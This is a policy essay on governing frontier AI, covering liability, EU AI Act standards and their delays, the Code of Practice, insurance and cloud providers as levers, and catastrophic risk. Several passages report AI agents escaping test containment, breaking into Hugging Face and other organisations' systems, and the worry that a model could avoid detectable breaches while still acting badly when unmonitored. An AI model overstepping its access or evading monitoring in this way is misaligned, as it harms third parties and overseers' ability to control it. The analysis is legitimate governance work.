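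Even when misuse of a model does injure someone, negligence law may be a poor way to govern how developers build it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that liability suits many ordinary injuries from AI, but questions whether judges and juries should decide how careful a developer must be to prevent misuse by its customers. Ramakrishnan has more confidence in negligence law. If a model had behaved much like a human criminal, he would let a jury hear the case without further proof of carelessness. This would make it easier to bring a case over an AI agent's break-in to trial, but it would still apply only after the break-in had happened.

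Crypto is the closest of the three to preventive enforcement, because the SEC only had to show that a company had sold or traded securities without registering first, not that anyone had lost money. Congress had created that duty to register in the 1930s, after the stock market crash. No federal statute requires developers to register a frontier model before releasing it, so an agency would have no similar duty to enforce against them.

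## Are technical standards ready sooner than laws?

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to make, test or manage something, such as a screw thread or a safety audit. Companies can usually choose whether to follow one. Regulators, customers and judges could use a good standard for frontier AI to learn what a careful developer does, without a legislature having to settle the details. But standards are not reliably quicker than laws. The first European standard written for the EU's AI Act took slightly longer to gain legal effect than the Act took to go from proposal to law.

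### Who writes standards, and how

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies that bring together national standards organisations. They write AI standards in a joint committee set up in 2017. Europe's equivalents, CEN and CENELEC, created their own joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency within the Commerce Department, publishes guidance under its own name but cannot regulate AI developers.

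At ISO and CEN, experts nominated by national standards bodies write a draft, and those bodies then comment and vote on it. They aim for consensus, which means that nobody with an important stake still firmly objects. An ISO standard passes its final vote if two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO says the process usually takes about three years.

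A European standard that supports a law needs extra steps. The European Commission first sends a request that lists the legal requirements the standard must cover. JTC 21 writes a draft and opens it to a public enquiry. National members then normally hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

### How a voluntary text gains force

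Once the Official Journal cites the text, it becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that follows the standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that thinks the company has broken the law has to prove the breach. Companies may comply in some other way, but they then have to show that they meet the law's requirements.

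A buyer can also write a standard into a contract, much as the General Services Administration did with its own clause on language models. In a negligence case, a claimant can use a standard as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. Following the standard helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few other tugs carried radios. AI companies therefore cannot escape liability just by agreeing on a low standard.

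Some statutes refer to standards too. Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, sometimes lets companies rely on NIST's guidance on generative AI as part of a defence. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they use national and international standards.

### Elapsed times

| Text | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | First request for comments, July 2021 | January 2023 | 18 months |
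| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | After ISO and IEC set up their AI committee in 2017 | December 2023 | At most about six years |
| EN 18286, first standard for the AI Act | Commission's request, May 2023 | Published July 2026; legal effect October 2026 | 38 months; 41 to legal effect |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | First meeting, September 2024 | July 2025 | Just over 9 months |
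| EU AI Act | Proposed April 2021 | In force August 2024 | 39 months |

The two quickest texts did not need a vote by national standards bodies. NIST consulted widely on its framework but decided the wording itself. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice. They took comments from nearly 1,000 participants and produced three drafts before settling the final text. They still missed the 2 May 2025 deadline by ten weeks.

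Both texts also depended partly on legislation. Congress had told NIST to write its framework. The AI Act provided for the Code and created the duties that the Code explains, without which the Code would be another set of voluntary promises.

The comparison is a little unfair to the European standards bodies, because the Commission requested the standards over a year before the Act was final, and legislators kept changing the text. Companies also had no immediate obligations when the Act entered into force. Its first bans applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025.

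### How late standards helped to delay the law

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, for the Act's rules on quality management, although adopting it would have saved time. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the two texts define risk in fundamentally different ways. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own goals, whereas the Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risks to its own goals well and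 still sell a product that treats job applicants unfairly.

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. That October, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote, and any comments would have to wait for the next version.

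EN 18286, on quality management, was further along. Its enquiry began on 30 October 2025, and it gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. It is still the only harmonised standard for the Act.

By then EU legislators had postponed the duties that the standards were meant to explain. These duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to late standards and slow preparations by national governments. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start, according to the law firm Cooley.

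| High-risk AI systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Industry pressure also contributed, along with the late standards. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. The missing standards gave them a strong argument, since companies would have had to comply without knowing what the authorities expected.

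Legislators took only about eight months to pass the postponement, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The remaining standards may be ready in time for the new dates. In its catalogue, CEN-CENELEC forecasts publication of the cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) in January 2027 and the logging standard (*prEN 18229-1*) in May 2027. The Commission took about three months to check and cite EN 18286. If it took about as long with these standards, companies would have at least a few months to prepare.

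### Certifying a process and judging a model

The postponement did not affect the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires much less of a frontier developer than the Code does. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, give staff clear responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and its models still gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during later tests. These incidents do not make the certificate wrong, because the auditor checks whether a company has a process for managing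 risk, not whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

EN 18286 also concerns a company's process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a standard for providers of high-risk systems. NIST's framework covers all kinds of AI and organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It does not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop.

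The Code's safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must examine at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people.

The developer has to test the model for these dangers, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and add safeguards if the risk is too high. If the safeguards are not enough, it should not release the model. It must also protect the model weights, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

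The Code also contains some management rules. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must say who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The Code's main weakness is that developers largely choose their own limits. Two companies could find the same danger in their models and reach opposite decisions about release, and both could say they had followed the Code. Signing is also voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

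### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict access to it, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

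The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received them. Some questions concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

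OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, the EU AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had not announced a fine or ordered a model off the market.

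Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had not released the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but an agent that escapes from a closed test is not clearly in either category. If the exemption applies, the Act's strongest powers may not cover some of frontier developers' most dangerous work.

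The Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, Yicai reported in August. For the Act's most demanding duties, the signatories of an open letter to EU leaders want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results for itself (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

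### American work on agents and evaluations

CAISI, the part of NIST that tests frontier models for the government, is the US body closest to this work. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests of language models. Developers and governments can get very different results from the same model if they give it different tools or amounts of time, so shared testing methods would make safety claims easier to compare.

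In February CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to take part early, before the results influence government purchasing and supervision.

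This work could help a business tell whose agent it is dealing with and what the agent may do. It is less relevant to the failures of July 2026, when OpenAI's problem was containing its own agents during a test. Frontier companies are developing some of the more relevant measures themselves, including a shared scale for jailbreak severity and the control standards due in January under the White House accord.

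### Do companies dominate the committees?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclosed their clients, and it said meeting minutes should be public.

The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are their main users. It also cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved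 under the AI Act* (2026).

The survey is inconclusive. The Commission admitted that it had no official figures and could not see whom the experts worked for, only which national body had appointed them. An "independent" consultant may have a technology company as a client. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years. The EU gives the four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards of every kind.

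Companies may gain from slow standards work as well as from weak standards, since late standards helped to delay the law. Nobody has shown that any company deliberately delayed JTC 21's work, but a committee whose members can benefit from missing a deadline needs outside scrutiny.

The Commission is right that the committees need people from industry, because few outsiders know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities or keep an agent inside a test environment. But this expertise does not entitle companies to decide how much risk the public should accept, and the committees can use it without hiding who their members are. The Commission argues that draft standards are not yet part of EU law and that releasing working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. That might justify withholding drafts, since the two bodies sell the finished standards, but it is a poor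 reason to conceal who employs the people writing them.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. Her office announced this two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Commission already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on who takes part. If it requests standards for general-purpose models, it could also ask the two bodies to publish the experts' employers and clients.

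## Can insurers and compute providers hold AI developers to conditions?

Insurers can refuse to cover a developer's losses, and cloud companies can refuse to rent it chips, so either could use an ordinary contract to demand safety measures. So far, most insurers have tried to exclude AI from their policies, and no cloud company has publicly cut off a frontier developer over safety.

### How an insurer can change a company's conduct

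Underwriting is the work of deciding whether to insure someone, at what price and on what terms. An underwriter asks the applicant about its safeguards and past accidents, and may send an auditor to check the answers. The price depends on the expected loss. If a company has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost the insurer $100 million, the expected loss is:

1% × $100 million = $1 million

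The insurer has to charge at least that much to break even. If better monitoring halved the chance of an accident, the insurer could take $500,000 off the premium, which would give the company a reason to pay for the monitoring. The insurer can also make the monitoring a condition of cover, or leave the company to pay the first part of any loss.

Insurance can also make companies more careless because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' checks outweigh this problem and concludes that the checks are most useful against catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, since customers already punish companies for faulty products. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents.

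Insurers have improved safety in other industries. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments still adopt its safety codes. Car insurers fund crash tests that have influenced how manufacturers design vehicles. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives these examples. It argues that insurers are now the most important regulators of how American businesses use AI, but that they regulate by withdrawing coverage. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, sponsored the study, which recommends such checks.

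### The exclusions of 2026

Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, published three optional exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Insurers can add them to commercial general liability policies, which cover a business's liability for injuring other people or damaging their property.

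| Form | Harm from generative AI that the insurer no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because a claimant mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI had not caused the harm.

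More than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. By April 2026 the regulators had approved over 80% of the requests, according to reporting by *The Information* that CSIS cites. But approval does not show that insurers are using the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained the option and said it had no plans to use it. In July a Verisk executive who helped write the standard forms did not know how many insurers had adopted them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. Two months later *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies.

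These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, and they do not require a developer to do anything. A business without cover might buy less AI or ask the developer to accept more of the risk. But OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that even large customers accept such terms because so few companies sell frontier models. However, developers commonly promise to protect customers against copyright claims.

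The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI were exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies were already paying some claims, and the professors expected a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

### Specialist policies and the AIUC-1 standard

The market for AI insurance is small. Munich Re sells a policy that pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer in losses from AI errors, and AIUC offers up to $50 million.

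AIUC comes closest to using insurance as a form of regulation. It insures only AI systems that meet its own standard, AIUC-1, with outside checks every quarter. Its co-founder Rune Kvist compared this to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags, according to Fortune (2025). ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells AI voice agents, was the first company to get a policy this way. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures (Insurtech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*).

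AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so it has a commercial reason to let companies pass. Its founders reply that losses on agents it had certified would hurt AIUC directly. But even a strict test of a voice agent would reveal little about how a frontier developer trains its models or contains them during experiments.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic cover their own liability

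The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Another source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, but everyone the newspaper asked agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025). Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost $1.5 billion, five times the higher figure, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not pay for all of it. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

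Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can make a company's finances easier to manage, but it does not bring in an outsider with money at stake who might demand safer conduct.

Insurers have little leverage when they offer so little cover. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, so a $300 million policy would equal about 0.2% of its cash. The company would probably not delay an important model to keep such a policy. Insurers may have more influence over individual executives, who want protection if shareholders sue them personally. Anthropic discloses in its filing that this insurance is becoming more expensive.

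### Why insurers hesitate

Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and few useful records exist for AI. CSIS lists cases in which AI systems produced false content, ranging from an Air Canada chatbot that cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars to a deepfake that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. An underwriter could learn almost nothing about the next claim from the average of such losses. Insurers also cannot easily see how customers use AI, and they have trouble judging models that developers release only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

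Shared models create a further difficulty. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year:

1,000 × 1% = 10 claims a year, on average

If the 1,000 customers' accidents are unrelated, the insurer will average 10 claims a year and rarely face more than 20, so it can plan for them. If the customers all depend on one AI model with a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once, the average is still 10, but the insurer will have no claims in most years and 1,000 in a bad one, which could bankrupt it. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry cannot afford one mistake by a developer that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

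Insurers may already cover much of the risk from AI agents without intending to. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that an AIUC study, written with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations, estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents could be in ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude it.

### The disappointing record of cyber insurance

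Cyber insurance is the example people in the industry mention most often. Over about twenty years, insurers excluded many digital losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for them. In a 2025 study, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that this market had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They may also have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

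After heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, many insurers began to insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. This was an improvement, but it came after years of losses, and the safeguard was cheap, well understood and easy for insurers to check. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a frontier model will behave safely.

CSIS accepts much of the criticism and blames the lack of shared incident data and reliable inspection. It therefore recommends a national database of AI incidents, which Schwarcz and Wolff also support. A voluntary database would not need a new statute, though CSIS thinks Congress would probably have to require companies to report the most serious incidents.

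### How nuclear power is insured

Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident in the 1950s, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. In its current form, the system has three parts:

- Each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance, which pays first.
- If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor.
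- Liability ends when that money runs out. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims, but has not fixed an amount.

With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the total available for one accident is:

$500 million + (95 × $166 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

Each nuclear operator could have to pay for an accident at another operator's plant, so each has a financial interest in its competitors' safety. The insurers also send engineers to inspect plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry founded its own inspection body, and another insurer began using that body's ratings to set premiums. Federal regulators also tightened their rules, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers contributed to safety.

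The main drawback is the cap on what operators pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, notes that the cap does not limit the damage an accident can do. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion, several times what the American scheme could provide.

Trout proposed a similar system for AI in an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). A frontier developer would be liable for certain catastrophes even if it had been careful, and victims would claim only from the developer, not its suppliers or customers. The law would require insurance and cap the developer's liability. Trout points out that a company already cannot pay more than it owns, so a cap set well above that amount need not encourage recklessness and, combined with compulsory insurance, would make more money available to victims. The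 AIUC study sketched a possible arrangement of about $500 million in private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

CSIS objects that reactors stand in known places under one regulator, while one faulty model could harm thousands of businesses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and developers might disagree about what counts as an AI incident. CSIS's objection applies more to insuring every business that uses AI than to insuring developers, since there are fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers shared a $20 billion fund equally, each would owe at most $4 billion, which Anthropic could pay from its cash.

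But the best precedent for insurers regulating catastrophic risk depends on a statute. Congress required nuclear operators to carry insurance, set the cap and made every operator contribute. Trout considers a specialist insurer owned by the developers the most promising arrangement, but thinks it is unlikely to appear without a government mandate.

### What a cloud company can see

Compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, have an advantage that insurers lack: they can see part of what the customer is doing. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, is hard to hide from the owner of the chips. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so the run would take:

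10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

That is equivalent to 30,000 chips running for more than three months. The provider knows who is paying for them and how long they have been running, even if it never reads the customer's code or data.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that governments use compute providers to help regulate AI developers. Providers would protect model weights and other sensitive material from theft, keep records of large customers, verify who those customers are and what kind of work they run, and help enforce the rules. A provider might report a very large training run to the government or suspend a developer that had broken a safety requirement. Patterns of chip use and network traffic can help providers distinguish training a model from running one.

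A customer could split a training run between several providers so that none of them saw all of it unless they pooled their records. Closer monitoring could also expose trade secrets and personal data. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a provider can measure the size of a training run without knowing whether the model has learned to carry out cyberattacks. The provider would need someone else to test the model and decide what was acceptable.

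### The customer identification rule of January 2024

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department's BIS proposed a rule that would have made part of this idea a legal duty, using a 1977 statute on economic emergencies. American cloud companies would have had to verify foreign customers' identities, make sure foreign resellers did the same, and certify each year that they had a working system for doing so. They would also have had to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have restricted or banned service to particular foreign customers.

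Public comments closed that April, but BIS never issued a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which contained the instruction to require reports on training runs. The identity checks were also based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not cancel. The November 2026 chip rule instead restricted the hardware supplied to data centres that serve Chinese companies.

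Even if the 2024 rule had taken effect, it would not have covered most frontier training, because it applied to foreign customers and the leading developers are American. It was mainly a way to identify who was using American computers from abroad.

### Parler and an Israeli intelligence unit

Cloud companies have cut off prominent customers under their terms of service. Amazon suspended the social network Parler in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, because of violent posts. Parler went offline almost at once. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore service, and Parler returned with another host about five weeks after going offline.

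In August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated using its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services in September. By then, the unit had reportedly moved the data.

Both companies acted faster than a court or regulator normally could, and both customers could switch to other providers. A frontier developer would find it harder to replace tens of thousands of chips at short notice, so threatening to cut it off could be more effective. But the two companies' decisions followed intense public criticism, and neither concerned how a developer trained or tested a model.

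### When the provider is also an investor or a competitor

In May 2026, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Elon Musk then wrote that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the companies' press release did not mention this condition. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called the arrangement a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

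Musk later gave a more commercial reason for wanting the chips back. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he said SpaceX might need the capacity if computing power became very scarce, and he described a 180-day lease that either side could afterwards cancel with 90 days' notice. A provider that competes with its customer could therefore withdraw service for business reasons and call it a safety decision. A useful safety condition would need a published definition of harm and someone other than the competitor to apply it.

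SpaceX also has a reason not to use its power. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX's share prospectus puts the deal at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. By ending the contract, SpaceX would give up about $45 billion over three years. That is only about 6% of the roughly $800 billion Anthropic has committed to spend on computing, much of it with larger suppliers.

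Those suppliers also have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and develop competing models, and Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI. Cutting off a developer would cost the provider revenue and part of its investment. Amazon's researchers still reported the weakness they found in Fable 5's safeguards, which preceded the government's June order. An investor may be willing to report a problem even if it would never cut off a developer's computing power.

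Some of the most capable developers do not depend on an outside provider. Google, Meta and SpaceX train models in data centres they own, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been investing in dedicated sites. If a developer runs its own machines, a duty to report large training runs would have to apply to the developer itself, and no cloud company could enforce it by ending a contract.

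## Do these levers reach catastrophic risk or only harms already under way?

Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk of mass death or of people permanently losing control over AI systems. Most cases against AI companies so far concern smaller harms that have already happened, such as pirated books and chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. Officials have acted a few times on dangerous capabilities before any mass harm occurred. They have the least influence over how developers use models internally, even though developers now have unreleased models far more capable than the ones they sell.

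### Four routes to a catastrophe

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), names loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among AI's serious risks. Theft of model weights is another risk, because a thief could use the model for cyberattacks or bioterrorism.

Someone who wants to carry out a biological attack but lacks the expertise to make a dangerous virus might get that expertise from a model. The developer can train the model to refuse and add classifiers that block such conversations, but these safeguards have to work from the first day of release because an epidemic can't be undone.

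Cyberattacks usually leave more room for correction, because small attacks tend to come before large ones and victims can repair their software. Holding a model back for a few weeks can help if defenders use the time to find and fix flaws.

Loss of control can begin before release, while a company is still training a model or letting it work on the company's own code. A rule that applies only from the launch date would come too late to prevent this.

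Developers also cannot recall stolen weights. A thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers, which stay on the developer's own servers, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

| Route | When a lever has to act | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Before release | Tests of the model's knowledge and safeguards |
| Cyberattack | Before release, though later repairs can limit the damage | Tests of its hacking ability and safeguards |
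| Loss of control | Before the model gets access to the company's systems | Training methods, monitoring records and internal incidents |
| Theft of weights | Before the theft | Network security and staff access to the weights |

Existing American powers cover these routes unevenly. For example, the federal testing framework's criteria for which models it covers leave out biological dangers. Trade secret law punishes people who steal weights, and securities law can require a listed company to disclose a theft, but neither requires a developer to guard its weights. Under President Biden's short-lived reporting duty, developers at least had to report how they guarded them.

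### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

Courts mostly deal with injuries that have already happened. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court accepted that an imminent and substantial risk can justify an injunction, but held that a risk alone does not entitle anyone to damages in federal court. European privacy authorities can act before anyone is hurt, as Ireland's did over Meta's training plans, but only to protect personal data.

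Liability can still prevent accidents if a company expects to pay for them and spends money to avoid them. This incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose that a developer's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is:

0.1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year

If the company is worth $500 billion, it cannot pay more than that, so the most it can expect to pay is:

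0.1% × $500 billion = $0.5 billion a year

The company faces only 5% of the expected loss. Suppose a safety programme costing $2 billion a year would halve the risk. It would save society an expected $5 billion a year but the company only $0.25 billion, so a company that cared only about money would refuse to pay for it.

The company would also gain nothing financially from reducing the damage unless the total fell below $500 billion. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes this point in an essay for Noema magazine, using the example of an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts its developer. The calculation leaves out executives' consciences and fear for their own lives, which may restrain them more than a lawsuit would.

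### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the worse outcome. Victims could collect this money because the company would still exist.

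The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the kind of incident Weil has in mind. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Ordinary damages would cover the cost of investigating the break-in and repairing the harm, while Weil's would also reflect the chance that a similar failure will one day end in disaster.

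The example above shows how large these damages would have to be. They need to make up the $9.5 billion a year that the developer does not expect to pay. If it has a 10% chance of a near miss each year, the award for each one should be:

$9.5 billion ÷ 10% = $95 billion

If the chance of a near miss is only 1%, the award rises to $950 billion, which the company cannot pay either. In this example, the method works fully only if near misses have at least about a 2% chance each year. Weil acknowledges that his framework can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones, and that it would not work well if companies expected those smaller incidents to be rare.

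It could also encourage developers to eliminate the warnings without reducing the danger behind them. A developer might train a model to stop committing small, detectable breaches without preventing it from committing a serious one when unmonitored. In a discussion of his forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a potential problem and argues that the damages should depend heavily on whether the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. That would improve the incentive, but it would require courts to settle a question on which AI researchers disagree.

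Current American law is an obstacle because, as Weil's post notes, it generally requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the injury. If a near miss caused $10 million in damage, the punitive award would normally stay below $100 million, about a thousandth of the $95 billion in the example.

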